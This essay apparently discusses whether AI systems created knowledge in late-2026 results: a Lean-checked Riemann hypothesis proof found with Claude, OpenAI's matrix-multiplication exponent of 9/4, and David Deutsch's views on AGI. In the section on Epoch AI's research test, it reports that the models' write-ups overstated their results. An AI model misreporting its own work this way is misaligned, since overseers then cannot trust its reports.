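Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it concerns the zeros of a certain function, and that it gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards,

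$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, and the formula allows an error of up to 550. Checking such cases one by one could never prove the claim for all $x$.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. In the note that accompanied it, Alpöge (2026) describes how the two of them divided the work. He had intended to attack the problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool it might need. The new proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which establishes a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. If a polynomial of degree $D$ has a zero of multiplicity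 $m$ at each of $N$ solutions, then

$$mN \le D$$

so a high multiplicity gives a tight limit on $N$. Over the whole numbers, multiplicity is hard to find. Alpöge compares the difficulty to differentiating a whole number.

Alpöge says he had them combine two ideas from a simplified problem and guided them to the right setting for trying something similar. There they replaced multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, so a thousand lifts when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expects this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The earliest step in his timeline dates from 6 October, and the work was finished by mid-November. He says that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits he has little mastery of the area the later steps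 belong to, and warns that his descriptions of them paraphrase a machine-written summary and might make no sense.

He released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but no paper. An attempt to write the proof in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than a half is either greater or less than a half.

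Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. A person therefore has to confirm only that the final theorem says what it should and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, made these checks for all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the roughly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems rely. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version, which six kernels accepted.

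On the traditional definition, Alpöge knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, because he believed it and a machine-checked proof is about as good a justification as there is. But by his own account he hadn't mastered the proof, and nobody else had read it. The middle of this proof is a much more important example of knowledge without a knower than Popper's logarithms.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

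A matrix is a square or rectangular table of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two-by-two matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. One can divide a large matrix into four blocks, treat it as a two-by-two matrix, and repeat the trick inside each block. Doubling $n$ then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows roughly as

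$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the lowest power of $n$ that the number of operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. Decades of work had brought the best known value down to about 2.37.

OpenAI's models proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. The faster method came in October, and the proof that no method can do better followed on 24 November in a 111-page paper. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes that paper. If we ignore constant factors, which may be enormous, an exponent of 9/4 means about a billion steps for $n = 10{,}000$, compared with a trillion for the school method.

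The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the second half more shocking than the first. He had never expected proving that $\omega$ is greater than 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that $\omega$ was 2.

People have begun to check and explain the result. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote up the October method within three weeks. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, reports rebuilding the Lean proof of the exponent from scratch and passing it through two checkers.

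The paper also contained a result that nobody had asked for. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the model needed to work out how hard it is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. It proved that the required circuit grows faster than the length of the list, whereas all earlier results of this kind had shown only growth in proportion to the length. Researchers had been stuck on this since the early 1970s. OpenAI's paper didn't draw attention to the result, but two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it when they read the proof.

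### Which reasons survive?

People chose both main problems. Riemann posed one, and the other goes back to Strassen. But a long proof involves many smaller problems, and the result about lists answers one that the model set for itself. Zamir concludes that the model solved its task without seeing the importance of what it had found, and that people still have to decide which questions matter. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI had said something similar about an earlier result in 2026, that the model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. So there is still a good case that these programs are much worse at choosing problems than at solving them. They can still create the solutions, as Dantzig did for the problems he mistook for homework.

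The argument from fixed rules does badly. Human mathematicians work from fixed axioms too, and the forum defender's contrast was with a game of "finite moves on a finite board", which mathematics is not. One could still object that a computer might find any proof mindlessly, by listing every possible text and asking Lean to check each one. A rough calculation shows why this isn't what happened. If the short version of the Riemann proof has 40 characters to a line and each character is worth 6 bits, the number of texts of that length is

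$$2^{76{,}000 \times 40 \times 6} \approx 2^{18{,}000{,}000}$$

The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. The search had to be guided to a tiny part of this space, partly by Alpöge and partly by whatever Claude's training had put into its weights. No known method led straight to an answer for the Riemann hypothesis, as one does for adding 357 to 753.

The people who designed the training procedures didn't have the proofs either. But Claude and OpenAI's models, unlike AlphaZero, learned from centuries of human work, and some of their results depend on that work more than others. Earlier in 2026 an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several basic problems, including deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Its contribution was real but small. One of the computer scientists who wrote up the proof had tried the same approach with a student,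 whose notes date from 2023, but they had applied it to the wrong mathematical objects. The scientist said that, given those notes and two older papers, publicly available models could reach the result with two simple prompts.

Other cases look more original. In May, Physics World reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in elementary geometry, using ideas from algebraic number theory that OpenAI called unexpected. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, said that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had spent several weeks on an open problem before Claude solved it. He called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026).

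Mathematicians also inherit most of what they use, so relying on inherited ideas doesn't rule out creating new ones. Each idea therefore has to be judged separately. In the Riemann proof, Stepanov's argument is inherited, Alpöge chose the setting, and, if his account is accurate, the length of the chain is due to Claude.

The remaining issue is explanation. Collas (2026), a mathematician, argues that theorems and proofs were only the "residue" of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding, which machines don't supply. Fortune (2026) quotes another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, who says that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. He can reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million without a calculator, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. In the same July 2026 article, Buzzard said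 that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. The November proofs have made that judgement out of date, but not his account of understanding.

By this standard the new proofs do poorly so far. Zamir calls the matrix paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated", and Aaronson thinks understanding such solutions may take years. Rubinstein wrote a readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of several AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

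However, a reader's failure to understand a proof is weak evidence about what the program understood, just as a grandmaster's failure to learn from AlphaZero would be weak evidence about AlphaZero. Claude had at least some reason for proposing $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, since each lift was supposed to serve the same purpose as multiplicity. People can also have knowledge without this kind of understanding. Deutsch told Sana that he can prove line by line that Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, works, but has no intuition of why it does. It would be strange to say he doesn't know that it works.

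The inability to explain is therefore a reason to doubt that the programs have given mathematicians much explanatory knowledge yet, but a poor reason to deny that they helped to create knowledge. The 9/4 method is information that nobody had before October, and it would change how a computer multiplies matrices if someone programmed it in.

### A research task with no proof checker

A test from the same autumn had a very different result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

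Two newer models had already been exposed to the human method and did better, though they still didn't fully solve the task. Even a full solution would have been little evidence that they had created knowledge, because they could have used knowledge that people had created. Epoch AI was right to test models that had not been exposed to the method.

The results don't rule out that the first two models can create knowledge. A new method with 15 per cent of the gain is still a small piece of new and useful information, though 2 per cent is close to nothing. The results also can't be compared directly with the proofs, since OpenAI's matrix result came from a different, unreleased model. But the overstated write-ups suggest one reason mathematics may have gone so much better. When a model produces a faulty proof, Lean rejects it, and the model can try again. Experiments are noisier, and whoever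 runs them has to decide whether an improvement is real. Popper thought knowledge grows by guessing and then looking for mistakes in the guess. In mathematics the programs can leave much of the search for mistakes to Lean, whereas in Epoch AI's test they had to do more of it themselves and did it badly.

### What Deutsch has said

Deutsch's recent statements are more favourable to AI as a tool than those of some of his followers. He told Sana that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast, and that AI will greatly speed up progress if people use it sanely, as printing and computers did. But he also said that a language model is "almost the opposite" of an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means a program that is as creative as a person and would have a person's rights. The summary of an earlier talk (Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*) already includes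 the point that AI is "the opposite of AGI".

His main argument in the interview contrasts adding two numbers, which has a well-defined objective, with gardening. A gardener has no fixed idea of the finished garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it. This improves on the point that people choose the problems, because here the aim itself changes during the work. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is more like adding two numbers, since the target had not changed since 1859. But Fermat's last theorem was also a fixed target when Andrew Wiles spent seven years on it, and nobody thinks he was only applying existing knowledge.

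Deutsch offered Sana another definition of knowledge. In most of the universe, he said, large and energetic things push small ones around. He defined knowledge as information that reverses this, as when someone with a stone axe fells a tree much heavier than they are. Like his persistence definition, this gives no reason to exclude information that a program produced.

When an interviewer asked what would be a sign of AGI, Deutsch said to look in a book or a paper, rather than in the machine, for a theory that explained what general intelligence is and how to program it. He is right that such a theory would be strong evidence. It is less clear that creativity requires one, because evolution produced creative people without any theory of creativity.

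Deutsch has since accepted a different kind of evidence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he agreed with a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It would be convincing, Deutsch agreed, if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. He says we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking mainly consists of choosing motivations.

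He made both statements in 2025, before the proofs, and did not retreat from his earlier view in either. The Riemann proof would fail the test he accepted, because Alpöge chose the problem as a student, and the story of how he and Claude solved it is mostly his. But Altman's test is for general intelligence, not for knowledge. Evolution has no motives and no story to tell, so it would fail too, yet Deutsch gives it full credit for the knowledge in a bat's genome.
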